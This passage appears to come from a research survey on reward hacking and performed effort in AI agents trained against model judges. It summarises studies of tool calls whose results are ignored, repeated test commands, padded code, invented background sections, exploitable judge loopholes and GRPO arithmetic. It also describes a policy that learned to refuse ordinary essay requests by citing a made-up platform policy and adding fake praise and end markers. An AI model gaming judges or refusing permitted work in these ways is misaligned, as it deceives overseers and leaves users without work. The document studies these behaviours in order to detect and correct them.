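No study seems to have separated the effect of figures as a sign of effort from other differences between reports. That would require giving judges the same text with and without charts that add nothing to it, or with correct charts and wrong ones. Researchers have instead compared systems that differ in several ways at once.

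*MM-ReportBench* (2026) tests reports that models write from data tables. Without charts, the overall score fell from 66.8 to 38.2. Much of that fall may be automatic, because the overall score includes marks for visuals. But the marks for text also fell, from 57.3 to 49.1 on one measure and from 35.5 to 29.3 on another. The researchers suggest that making a chart forces the model to check its data, in which case the effort does improve the report.

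The same benchmark offers some evidence that text and charts affect each other's marks. When one judge scored both together, it gave 8 to 12 points more than separate judges did, and the correlation with human experts fell from 0.89 to 0.72. Good charts may have raised the marks for weak text, or the reverse, but the comparison doesn't show which.

More charts can also accompany a higher score when fewer of them are right. In *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), researchers compared versions of a report-writing system:

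| Version | Charts per report | Verified as correct | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of searching | 3.16 | 77.7% | 3.70 |
| Repeated searching | 4.46 | 70.3% | 3.82 |
| Repeated searching and revised chart plans | 8.63 | 86.1% | 3.89 |

Between the first version and the second, the number of charts and the quality score rose while the share of correct charts fell. A judge impressed by charts would produce this pattern, but so would one that valued the extra information from repeated searching. The difference of 0.12 is also small. In *Multimodal DeepResearcher* (2025), reports produced without the chart-refinement step lost 80% of comparisons on 20 topics, but refinement can correct a chart as well as make it look better.

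Including images doesn't guarantee a high score. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a judge that could see images to compare several report-writing systems. Their own illustrated reports scored 45.2 on one benchmark, almost the same as the best text-only system's 45.0. Another system that included images scored 36.4, below all the text-only ones. The systems differed in much more than their images, so we can't tell from the scores what the images contributed.

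Some rubrics reward the look of research directly. Zhang and colleagues' rubric for page layout gives marks for a variety of visual forms, such as tables, icons and charts. Their separate rubric for images scores whether each image adds information and supports the text. *CogGen* (2026) goes further and gives the lowest mark when the figures only repeat the text. A judge that follows this rubric should not reward decorative charts, but it could still reward an informative-looking chart with the wrong numbers unless it checks the data.

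## Tool calls and thorough-looking code

A language model can't search the web or run a program by itself. To do either, it makes a tool call, which is a request written in a fixed format. Outside software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. An agent is a model that works through a task by alternating between reasoning and tool calls. A judge can see every search and test in the agent's trajectory, the full record of the run, so an agent that made thirty calls can look more diligent than one that made three.

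A genuine tool call may still contribute nothing, because the model could have given the same answer without it or doesn't use what the tool returned. A researcher can test this by changing the tool's result, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether its reasoning and answer change. Suppose a model looks up when a bridge opened, finds a page that gives 1932, and answers "1932". If the researcher changes the date on the page to 1957 and the model still answers "1932" without mentioning the conflict, the search did not affect the answer. A search that only confirms the answer the model would have given anyway can still pass this test, if a contradictory page would have changed the model's reasoning or answer.

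In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call it "tool-call hacking" when an agent earns a high training reward with well-formed calls and right answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They apply the term only to tools that look things up. They argue that misusing a calculator or a code interpreter usually produces a wrong value or an error message. An agent can ignore a search result without leaving any such trace.

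### Rewarding the call but not its use

Developers often train research agents with a reward of this form:

reward = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

The format score measures whether the agent wrote its calls and other output in the required form, and the answer score measures whether its final answer was right. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't include what a search returned. Suppose λ is 0.2, both scores are either 0 or 1, and an agent searches and formats all its output correctly. If its answer is right, it gets 1, whether it read the page or ignored it and answered from memory. If its answer is wrong, it still gets 0.2 for the formatting.

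Ma and colleagues describe two patterns that this reward produces. In the first, the agent relies almost entirely on a single tool. The researchers retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. After that, 94.6% of its calls were web searches, which return only titles, addresses and short extracts, and 3.2% opened pages to read them. This is poor research practice, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignored the extracts.

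The other pattern is closer to the definition. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if the search had worked, writing that it had found the information and would now check something else. They report seeing this consistently, but give only one example and no counts.

The remedy requires the agent to assess the results of every tool call before reasoning further. Software gives each returned document or paragraph an identifier, and the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the evidence it will use. The agent gains a point if the statement is well formed, the identifiers exist and the two parts agree, and loses a point otherwise. On its own, this reward would be easy to earn, since an agent could cite a real identifier and ignore the text behind it.

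A second reward therefore tests whether the statement depends on the evidence:

perturbation reward = s × (q′ − q)

Here q is the probability the agent gives to "yes, helpful" given the real results, and q′ is the probability after the researchers alter them. If the agent said yes, they replace the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and set s to −1, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent said no, they insert an invented passage that looks relevant and set s to +1, so the agent earns more if its probability of yes rises.

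This reward measures changes in the helpfulness verdict, not in the answer, so an agent could learn to give sensible verdicts and still answer from memory. The inserted passage also doesn't have to be true, which means the agent earns credit for recognising relevance even if it can't recognise a false source.

A third reward is for the answer. Early in training, it depends mostly on whether a judge, GPT-4o-mini, finds that the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent gets more questions right, it depends more on whether the answer matches the known one. The total is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the agent breaks the basic format.

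Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on seven sets of factual questions. A language-model judge marked more of its answers correct than those of the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points. By this measure, the model beat all the other systems on all seven sets. It came first on only four by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The training reward also included a language-model judge's marks for correctness, so F1 is a useful cross-check, and it suggests a real but smaller lead.

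Adding a tool that was useless for the task also hurt the new agent less. DeepResearcher's scores on two sets of biomedical questions fell by 7.1 and 4.5 points, while the new agent's fell by 1.7 and 0.4.

The rewards may not account for all of the advantage. Before reinforcement learning, the new agent learned from worked examples written by GPT-5. Those examples alone produced a weak agent, but they may have helped the later training. Ma and colleagues also don't report how often the finished agent's answers change when its evidence changes. The higher accuracy is what one would expect from an agent that uses its search results, but accuracy doesn't directly measure whether the agent uses them.

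### Needless searches that no judge rewarded

An agent can learn to make pointless tool calls even if it gets no credit for them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for a Python interpreter. They added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. One cue was the label "Source: WEB_INDEX_742", another was the word "REFERENCE", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

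After training, they gave the model maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web.

| Cue | Harder maths, with and without cue | School maths, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The largest increase in how often models searched was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on school maths. Models trained without any cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when they saw one.

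No judge had rewarded these searches. The judge only compared the final answer with the known one, giving a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Searching helped on the factual questions, where the cue was always present, so training reinforced searching when the cue appeared. The reward didn't penalize needless searches, so it gave the model no reason to avoid them. The needless searches were also hard to detect from the final answers, because the model got 83.0% of the school problems right with the web-index label and 84.4% without it.

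Training can reinforce whatever accompanies good answers, as it did in the earlier experiments with fixed bonuses. This can explain the agent's behavior in these trajectories even if it was neither being careful nor showing off for a judge.

The effect appeared only under narrow conditions. When the researchers weakened the link between the answer-tag instruction and searching to 80%, the increase on harder maths problems was still 11.7 points, but at 70% there was no increase. When cues on the maths problems suggested Python, needless Python calls did not rise comparably. The model had barely improved at those problems in training, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. Adding Python cues to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the agent first learning to use a tool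 well, and that it is stronger when the cue suggests that tool. They trained one small model for 30 steps, with one run per condition, so the thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

To remove the habit, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each needless call. GPT-5 Nano judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. A right answer now earned 0.5 with one needless call and nothing with two, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. After training with this penalty, the agent searched on no more than 0.3% of either kind of maths problem, even with a cue present, and its accuracy did not fall.

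The penalty may have been less targeted than these figures suggest. The cue never appeared on a maths problem in the main training runs, so the penalty can't have punished that combination directly. The agent may have learned not to search on maths problems at all, or to search less in general. Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for maths, so it isn't clear whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

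The necessity judge also doesn't receive the tool's output, so it would approve a necessary search even if the agent then ignored the result, which is the failure Ma and colleagues try to prevent.

Other developers penalise agents for not calling tools. In *ParaAgent* (2026), an agent earns part of its reward by successfully using the tools on a reference list. If a question requires outside information and the agent answers without evidence from a tool, its answer score is −0.5, even if it already knew the answer. This could encourage the agent to call tools just for show, but a judge also checks whether the tool results support the answer, so an agent that calls the tools but answers wrongly can't earn the full reward.

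A judge that looks for tool use can at least catch an agent that skips the work. *AgentVidBench* (2026) tests agents on questions about videos, and a judge scores each trajectory without knowing the right answer. The researchers wrote 50 fake trajectories that confidently gave the correct answer with plausible reasoning but no tool calls. The judge gave them an average of 0.096, compared with 0.758 for real trajectories on the same questions. An agent that makes the calls but ignores the results would be much harder to catch.

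### Ritual test runs

Programming agents can pad their work with unnecessary commands. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Lean4AgenticRL* while training agents to fix software and carry out terminal tasks. Their system divides each run into stages, such as reproducing a bug or checking a fix, and rewards the agent for meeting each stage's goals. Code checks some goals and a language-model judge checks the rest. If a goal required repeated attempts to fix a problem, an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything in between.

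Here, unlike in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a judge was rewarding the display. Wang and colleagues responded with six simple rules that software can check without a judge. An agent loses reward for:

- running the same command three times in a row
- issuing commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- printing fixed text that neither inspects nor changes anything
- running a script that only prints fixed text
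- taking a turn, other than the last, without any action
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed since the last time

The rules can only take reward away. If they also gave points for good calls, the agent could earn more by making more calls. A step in a successful run normally earns 1.5 if its stage met its goals and 0.5 if it didn't. In a failed run, it earns −0.8 or −1.2, respectively. A step that breaks a rule earns −1 at most, even in a run that solved the task. The researchers apply the stage rewards and penalties only when either none or at least 75% of the agent's attempts at a task succeed. Otherwise, the reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

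They tested the rules by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with tests for a correct fix. The model solved 44.0% of the issues before training, 56.0% after training with the rules and 49.4% after training without them. Training without the rules still helped, but less than half as much. It also raised repeated commands to 66.8% above the original model's level, and the resulting agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with the rules. Many of the extra commands printed fixed text or reread the same files.

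With the rules in place, this behaviour almost disappeared. But the researchers counted it with the same rules they used to penalise it, so they could have missed other kinds of padding, such as running slightly different commands for no reason. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that would help. It repeats steps in an existing trajectory and checks whether a judge prefers the longer version.

### Failed code that scores well

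The finished code can look thorough too, with comments, error handling and neatly divided functions. Tests provide an imperfect ground truth for comparison. Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes an audit of a judge that scores code without running it. The company sells evaluations of AI coding systems, so it has an interest in showing that judges need correcting and that its correction works.

In Faros AI's judge, one model explores the software project and writes a weighted checklist for the task, and another uses it to score each patch, a proposed set of code changes, from 0 to 1. The company took 217 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark that seven models had all attempted, and looked only at patches that had passed none of their task's tests. One model's patches in this group averaged 0.86, although it had solved only 16% of the tasks overall. A model that had solved 33% averaged lower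 on its patches that passed no tests.

Faros AI then compared patches written by the same model inside different coding tools, the software that lets a model read and edit a project. This time it used SWE-bench Verified and all failed patches. The table shows their average scores.

| Coding tool | Patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Patches by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Tools | 0.62 | – |
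| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |

For each model, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.21. Faros AI attributes this gap to coding style, since the underlying model was the same. But a coding tool also determines which files the model reads and whether it can test its changes, so one tool's failures may come closer to working than another's. The tools may also have failed on different tasks.

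To find out which features raised the scores, the company first looked at correlations. Models whose failed patches scored higher than expected also tended to write more logging (a correlation of 0.71), error handling (0.54) and comments (0.50). Two common signs of careful engineering are logging, which records what a program is doing, and error handling, which determines how it responds when something goes wrong.

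Matched pairs gave a different result. Adding neutral comments to failed patches changed the average score by −0.009, adding comments that claimed the patch was complete and correct changed it by +0.003, and deleting the original comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The company then added about nine lines of logging, four pieces of error handling and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, leaving the faulty logic unchanged. Scores fell by 0.05. Similar additions lowered scores by 0.07 in JavaScript and TypeScript and by 0.03 in Go. The judge took points off mainly for going beyond the scope of the task.

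Faros AI calls its finding an "effort halo", but none of the signs of effort it added raised the score. After ruling out the alternatives it tested, it concludes that the judge favours the overall structure of some models' code. It did not test this by changing a patch's structure without changing its behaviour.

Some of the high scores may be deserved. Faros AI found that about 1% of high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified were nearly correct patches that failed every test for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import. A patch can also fail because a test requires something the task never mentioned. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied 55 patches that it had labelled wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests. For 32 of them, the original issue may not have required what the failing test checked. Those tests were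 stricter than the ones Faros AI used, so the proportion doesn't carry over, but the same problem could affect any test suite.

### Better agents and more convincing failures

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) did the reverse of Faros AI's comparison, keeping much the same coding tool and varying the model inside it. Three judges read patches by 35 agents for the same 250 issues, without running them. Among failed patches for the same issue, the judges accepted more of those written by the more capable agents. The pattern was just as clear among eight versions of another coding agent, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's success rate and the judges' acceptance of its failed patches. The judges also got worse at telling right patches from wrong ones as the agents improved.

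Faros AI also reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between a model's success rate and the average score of its failed patches, and takes this as a sign that stronger models' failures are closer to correct. That may be true, but stronger models may also write wrong code whose faults are harder to find. Neither study can show how much each explanation contributes. Capability therefore accounts for some of the differences in score between models that might look like a preference for style, but it can't explain why the model that solved 16% of tasks outscored the one that solved 33%.

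Li also tested whether an agent's account of its work sways the judge. For 21 agents and 100 tasks, the judges saw some patches with the agent's closing message and some without. They were not detectably more likely to accept failed patches when they saw the message. In *Gaming the Judge*, by contrast, false claims of progress did sway judges of web agents. Li's judges could examine the patch itself, which may have made the message matter less.

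Judges can also penalise an agent for visible process. In a test with customer-service agents, one of Li's judges penalised a procedural habit that didn't affect the official score, and this reversed a nine-point gap between two agents.

Judges that can run the code do better, but they still accept many wrong patches that look plausible. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches that had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Two of the researchers work for a company that uses AI reviewers in its product. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests. Raising the effort setting from low to high reduced the share of wrong patches accepted from 67% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 65% to 49% for Sonnet 5.5, and from 78% to 51% for Haiku 5.5. If some of the 32 disputed patches were acceptable, the models made fewer mistakes than these figures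 suggest.

### When a comment does change the verdict

Academic experiments with matched pairs contradict Faros AI's result on comments. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took right and wrong solutions to beginners' programming contests and added the comment "correct code" at the top. The judges could see the task but had no tests or reference solution. For Python programs, they accepted these shares without and with the comment:

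| Judge | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% to 49% | 85% to 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% to 48% | 80% to 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% to 35% | 64% to 83% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 17% to 42% | 49% to 83% |

Much like visible reasoning, the comment made judges more willing to accept both correct and incorrect programs. Claude and Llama had been rejecting so many correct programs that their overall accuracy improved, but their false-positive rates rose sharply.

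Moon and colleagues also added functions that the program never used. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Adding more had a clearer effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only judge they tested this way. It accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs with no unused functions, 50% with four and 53% with eight. The programs with eight were over five times as long as the originals, so the effect may come from length rather than apparent complexity.

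The difference from Faros AI's results probably has several causes. Moon and colleagues used older judges and very short programs, in which one comment is a large part of what the judge reads. Their judges gave a single verdict on correctness, while Faros AI's rubric included items on staying within the task's scope, where unnecessary code loses points. Nobody seems to have given the same patches to both kinds of judge, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

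Some changes raised acceptance without making the code look more careful. Replacing the variable names with strings of 24 random letters made judges more favourable in 80% of the comparisons. Random names make code harder to follow, so the judges may have missed more mistakes. The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) left the code unchanged and added a distraction to the prompt, which lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between two sets of tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

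Code judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code as not meeting the requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tong and Zhang in which a judge marked down partly correct programs for lacking error handling that they didn't need. A model trained against that judge could score higher by adding the error handling, although Faros AI's judge would have lowered its score for the same addition.

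## How training against a judge produces performed effort

Training can lead a model to pad its answers with headings or repeat a test for no reason, whether or not it is trying to impress its judge. This behaviour can look like such an attempt, but the arithmetic of a single training step shows how it can arise without one.

### One training step

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same question. A typical step has four parts:

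1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

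Suppose the judge gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects, and let q be the share of the eight that it accepts. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

and the advantage of a rejected one is −√(7q / (8(1 − q))).

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
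| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

When the judge accepts only one of eight answers, training reinforces that answer more than four times as strongly as it reinforces each accepted answer when the judge accepts six. If the judge accepts all eight or none, the scores are identical and the policy learns nothing from that question.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the accepted answer was right. On a hard question, seven honest attempts might fail while an eighth attempt, also wrong, passes because its display of effort fools the judge. That attempt gets the full 2.47. On an easy question where five honest attempts also pass, it would get only 0.54. Training therefore reinforces such displays most on hard questions, where honest attempts seldom pass.

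Most displays fool a judge only some of the time, and these can lose out on easy questions. If the judge accepts a display with probability f, its average advantage is roughly

√(7/8) × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is positive only when f is greater than q. Take a display that the judge accepts 37% of the time. On questions where it accepts 21% of all answers, the average advantage is +0.37, so training makes the display more common. Where it accepts 64% of all answers, the average is −0.53, and training makes the display rarer.

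GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer succeeds because of one correct step, its headings and its closing "verification" paragraph get as much credit as that step. This is one way training can reinforce features that merely accompany success, such as the needless web searches that no judge had rewarded.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small preference for effort signals affect training as much as a large one. In the simple model, a score is a × correctness + b × effort signals. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, seven carry one effort signal and the eighth carries two. Seven answers then score b and one scores 2b. The answer with the extra signal has an advantage of 2.47 whether b is a whole point or a hundredth of a point. In practice, noise in the judge's scores hides the effect of a very small b. But when a judge can't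 distinguish a group of answers by their correctness, even a mild preference for headings can decide which of them training reinforces.

### Which display the policy finds

A judge may accept a dozen kinds of empty answer, but training can only reinforce the ones that the policy already writes now and then. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

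exposure = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

The number of times per step that a judge would reward a pattern at the start of training depends on how often the policy writes the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. One such pattern was a reasoning opener, a phrase that announces some reasoning and then stops. One judge accepted it on 37% of problems and another on 61%. With 256 answers per step, a policy that writes the opener 4% of the time would earn 256 × 0.04 × 0.37 = 3.8 rewards per step from the first judge. A policy that writes it 1.2% of the time would earn 256 × 0.012 × 0.61 = 1.9 from the second. The first judge is harder to fool but would give twice as many rewards, because its policy writes the opener more often.

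Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems to test whether exposure predicts what a policy learns. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The researchers studied 14 patterns that contain no answer to the problem but were already known to fool such judges, including stray symbols, bare claims to be correct and the reasoning opener.

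The model wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too few for training to reinforce. So the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that how often the model wrote a pattern did not depend on how easily the pattern fooled the judge.

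The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. In 12 runs, the policy came to exploit a pattern, meaning that accepted wrong answers with that pattern rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next check. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2.

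The main runs were artificial in that planted patterns filled about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other was more likely to fool the judge. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Exploited first | Written, accepted | Exposure | Other pattern | Written, accepted | Exposure |
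|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1%, 61% | 3.3 | Promise of a proof | 0.6%, 90% | 1.4 |
| Lone symbol | 2.5%, 69% | 4.3 | Reasoning opener | 0.7%, 86% | 1.5 |
| Promise of a proof | 1.4%, 90% | 3.2 | Fake system message | 1.9%, 30% | 1.4 |

The researchers correctly predicted the winner from exposure in all six runs. They recorded these predictions before training, along with a range of steps in which they expected exploitation to begin, and in every run it began within that range. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

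Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy takes up first. In both runs with the lone symbol and the reasoning opener, the policy took up the symbol first, then switched to the opener. The formula for the average advantage explains this. At first the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so either pattern beat the average, and the symbol was reinforced faster because the policy wrote it more often. Once most answers in each group were symbols, the group's acceptance rate approached the symbol's rate of 69%. The opener, which the judge accepted 86% of the time, could still beat that average.

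All 12 cases of exploitation came from the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. None came from the 12 runs that combined planted patterns with easy problems. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers on the hard problems and 61% to 67% on the easy ones, so an accepted pattern got about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

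A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how safe it was to train against. The judge that accepted the reasoning opener 61% of the time was the other judge with extra training in checking maths answers. It was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. Blocking a single pattern didn't help for long either. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the first run.

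Some judges rarely accepted these patterns. A small model built only to check answers accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Of two larger general-purpose models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. The researchers didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because its acceptance rates were too low for exploitation to be likely.

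The experiment explains how a policy picks among loopholes it already produces. It doesn't show how often policies find loopholes without help, and the three control runs without planting had no exploitation. Most of the patterns also aren't signs of effort. Chat models write headings, lists and confident background detail all the time, but rarely stray symbols, so a policy would not need to find these signs of effort by chance. If they make a judge even slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, the policy could earn extra reward from the first step. Nobody has measured exposure for such features, but a training run that went wrong in early 2026 fits the idea.

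### Headings and invented context

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in a project meant to train models to admit when a question has no answer. The project included 16 GRPO runs across four models and four mixtures of training rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the known one and rewarded those it judged correct.

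The scores hardly changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred more, the share of HotpotQA answers that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 30% to about 95%. The same happened on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, where the share rose from about 5% to about 95%. Su used SimpleQA only for testing, so such a large gain there was suspicious.

A simple check was to search each answer for the known answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the known answer. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3%, and 8.0% had contained it. The model's answers had become no better, and 85% of those that GPT-4o accepted after training lacked the known answer. On HotpotQA it accepted 50.7%, while 16.0% contained the known answer. (The post doesn't explain why these samples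 score so far below the 95% on the training curves.)

A search for matching words can miss a right answer that is worded differently, or accept an answer that mentions the right name but settles on another. These errors are unlikely to explain a 25-point gap that no other model in the comparison showed. GPT-4o's grading was also consistent. When Su had it grade the same answers five times, at least 95% got the same grade every time.

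On HotpotQA, 59% of the answers now had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer, with more bold type and bullet points. The invented context is a clear example of performed effort, because it looks like background research but contributes nothing to the answer.

Su tested whether appearance alone could change the judge's grades. Two models reformatted the answers with headings and bullets while keeping the content, and GPT-4o then graded them again.

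| Answers | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA, after training | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA, before training | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA, after training | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the scores of the original model's answers by 7 to 15 points. It lowered the trained model's scores in three of four cases, and Su takes this as a sign that the model had already learned the format GPT-4o scored highest. The fourth case doesn't fit this explanation, because GPT-4o's reformatting raised the trained model's SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the original model's.

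The language model that wrote the test's matched pairs may have changed more than the formatting, a common weakness of such pairs. It may have added the right answer, or removed a doubt that had led the judge to reject the original. Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the right answer. Even if the test is sound, formatting accounts for only about half of the SimpleQA gap between the original model (5.3%) and the trained one (31.3%). The invented context may account for some of the rest.

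GPT-4o had the known answer throughout, so it didn't need to know the facts to catch these mistakes. Its long instructions, with worked examples and rules for borderline cases such as hedged answers and missing parts of names, may have been part of the problem. Su has since switched to a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem again in many later runs. But it had appeared in only one of the first 16 runs, so its absence doesn't prove that the old prompt caused it.

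Three other models trained on HotpotQA alone with the same judge didn't learn the trick, which suggests that what a policy discovers depends largely on chance. The long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb also fits a feedback loop in which each reward makes a display more common and so brings more rewards, though the post doesn't report how often headings appeared at each step.

### Judges that reason

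A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it might be better at distinguishing good work from the appearance of effort. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended requests such as essays, which have no single correct answer. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used the smaller models as judges to train three policies with GRPO, and checked whether the policies had also improved according to gpt-oss-120b's scores.

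Judges that gave a mark without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies trained against them reached the top mark of 9 from their own judge, but their marks from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by both measures. This difference was hard to predict from the judges' accuracy. The table shows how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies trained against them.

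| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' final marks |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from marks only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, also copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, also copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the standard slightly less than the 14B judge without reasoning, yet policies trained against it earned far better marks. Judges that had learned to write about 40 or 200 tokens of reasoning led to worse policies, on average, than one that wrote about 1,000.

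Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the most successful model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to succeed, it refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade the request. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

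This is deceptive, but it isn't a display of effort. The policy had learned that an apparently justified refusal with a good review attached earns more reward than an honest attempt at the essay. Training reinforced what the judge accepted, whether or not it looked like effort, as it did with the tangled programs that got past Wen and colleagues' human raters.

The trick also worked on judges that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the policy's answers high marks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the policy beat the baseline answers 89.6% of the time. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%), both much stronger models. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it won only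 39.1% of the time.

Another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. When its answers restated the user's request, they added requirements that they themselves met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the competing answer for missing them.

The policies trained against reasoning judges earned the high marks in the table by fooling both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b, so the marks don't show that the policies were good. Without reading the answers, the researchers could have mistaken the marks for success. The judges that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also have copied its blind spots, so that a trick that worked on them worked on gpt-oss-120b too, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. The other two policies trained against these judges did less well on Arena-Hard-V2,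 so this training doesn't always produce a near-perfect trick.

### Better judges and the pace of hacking

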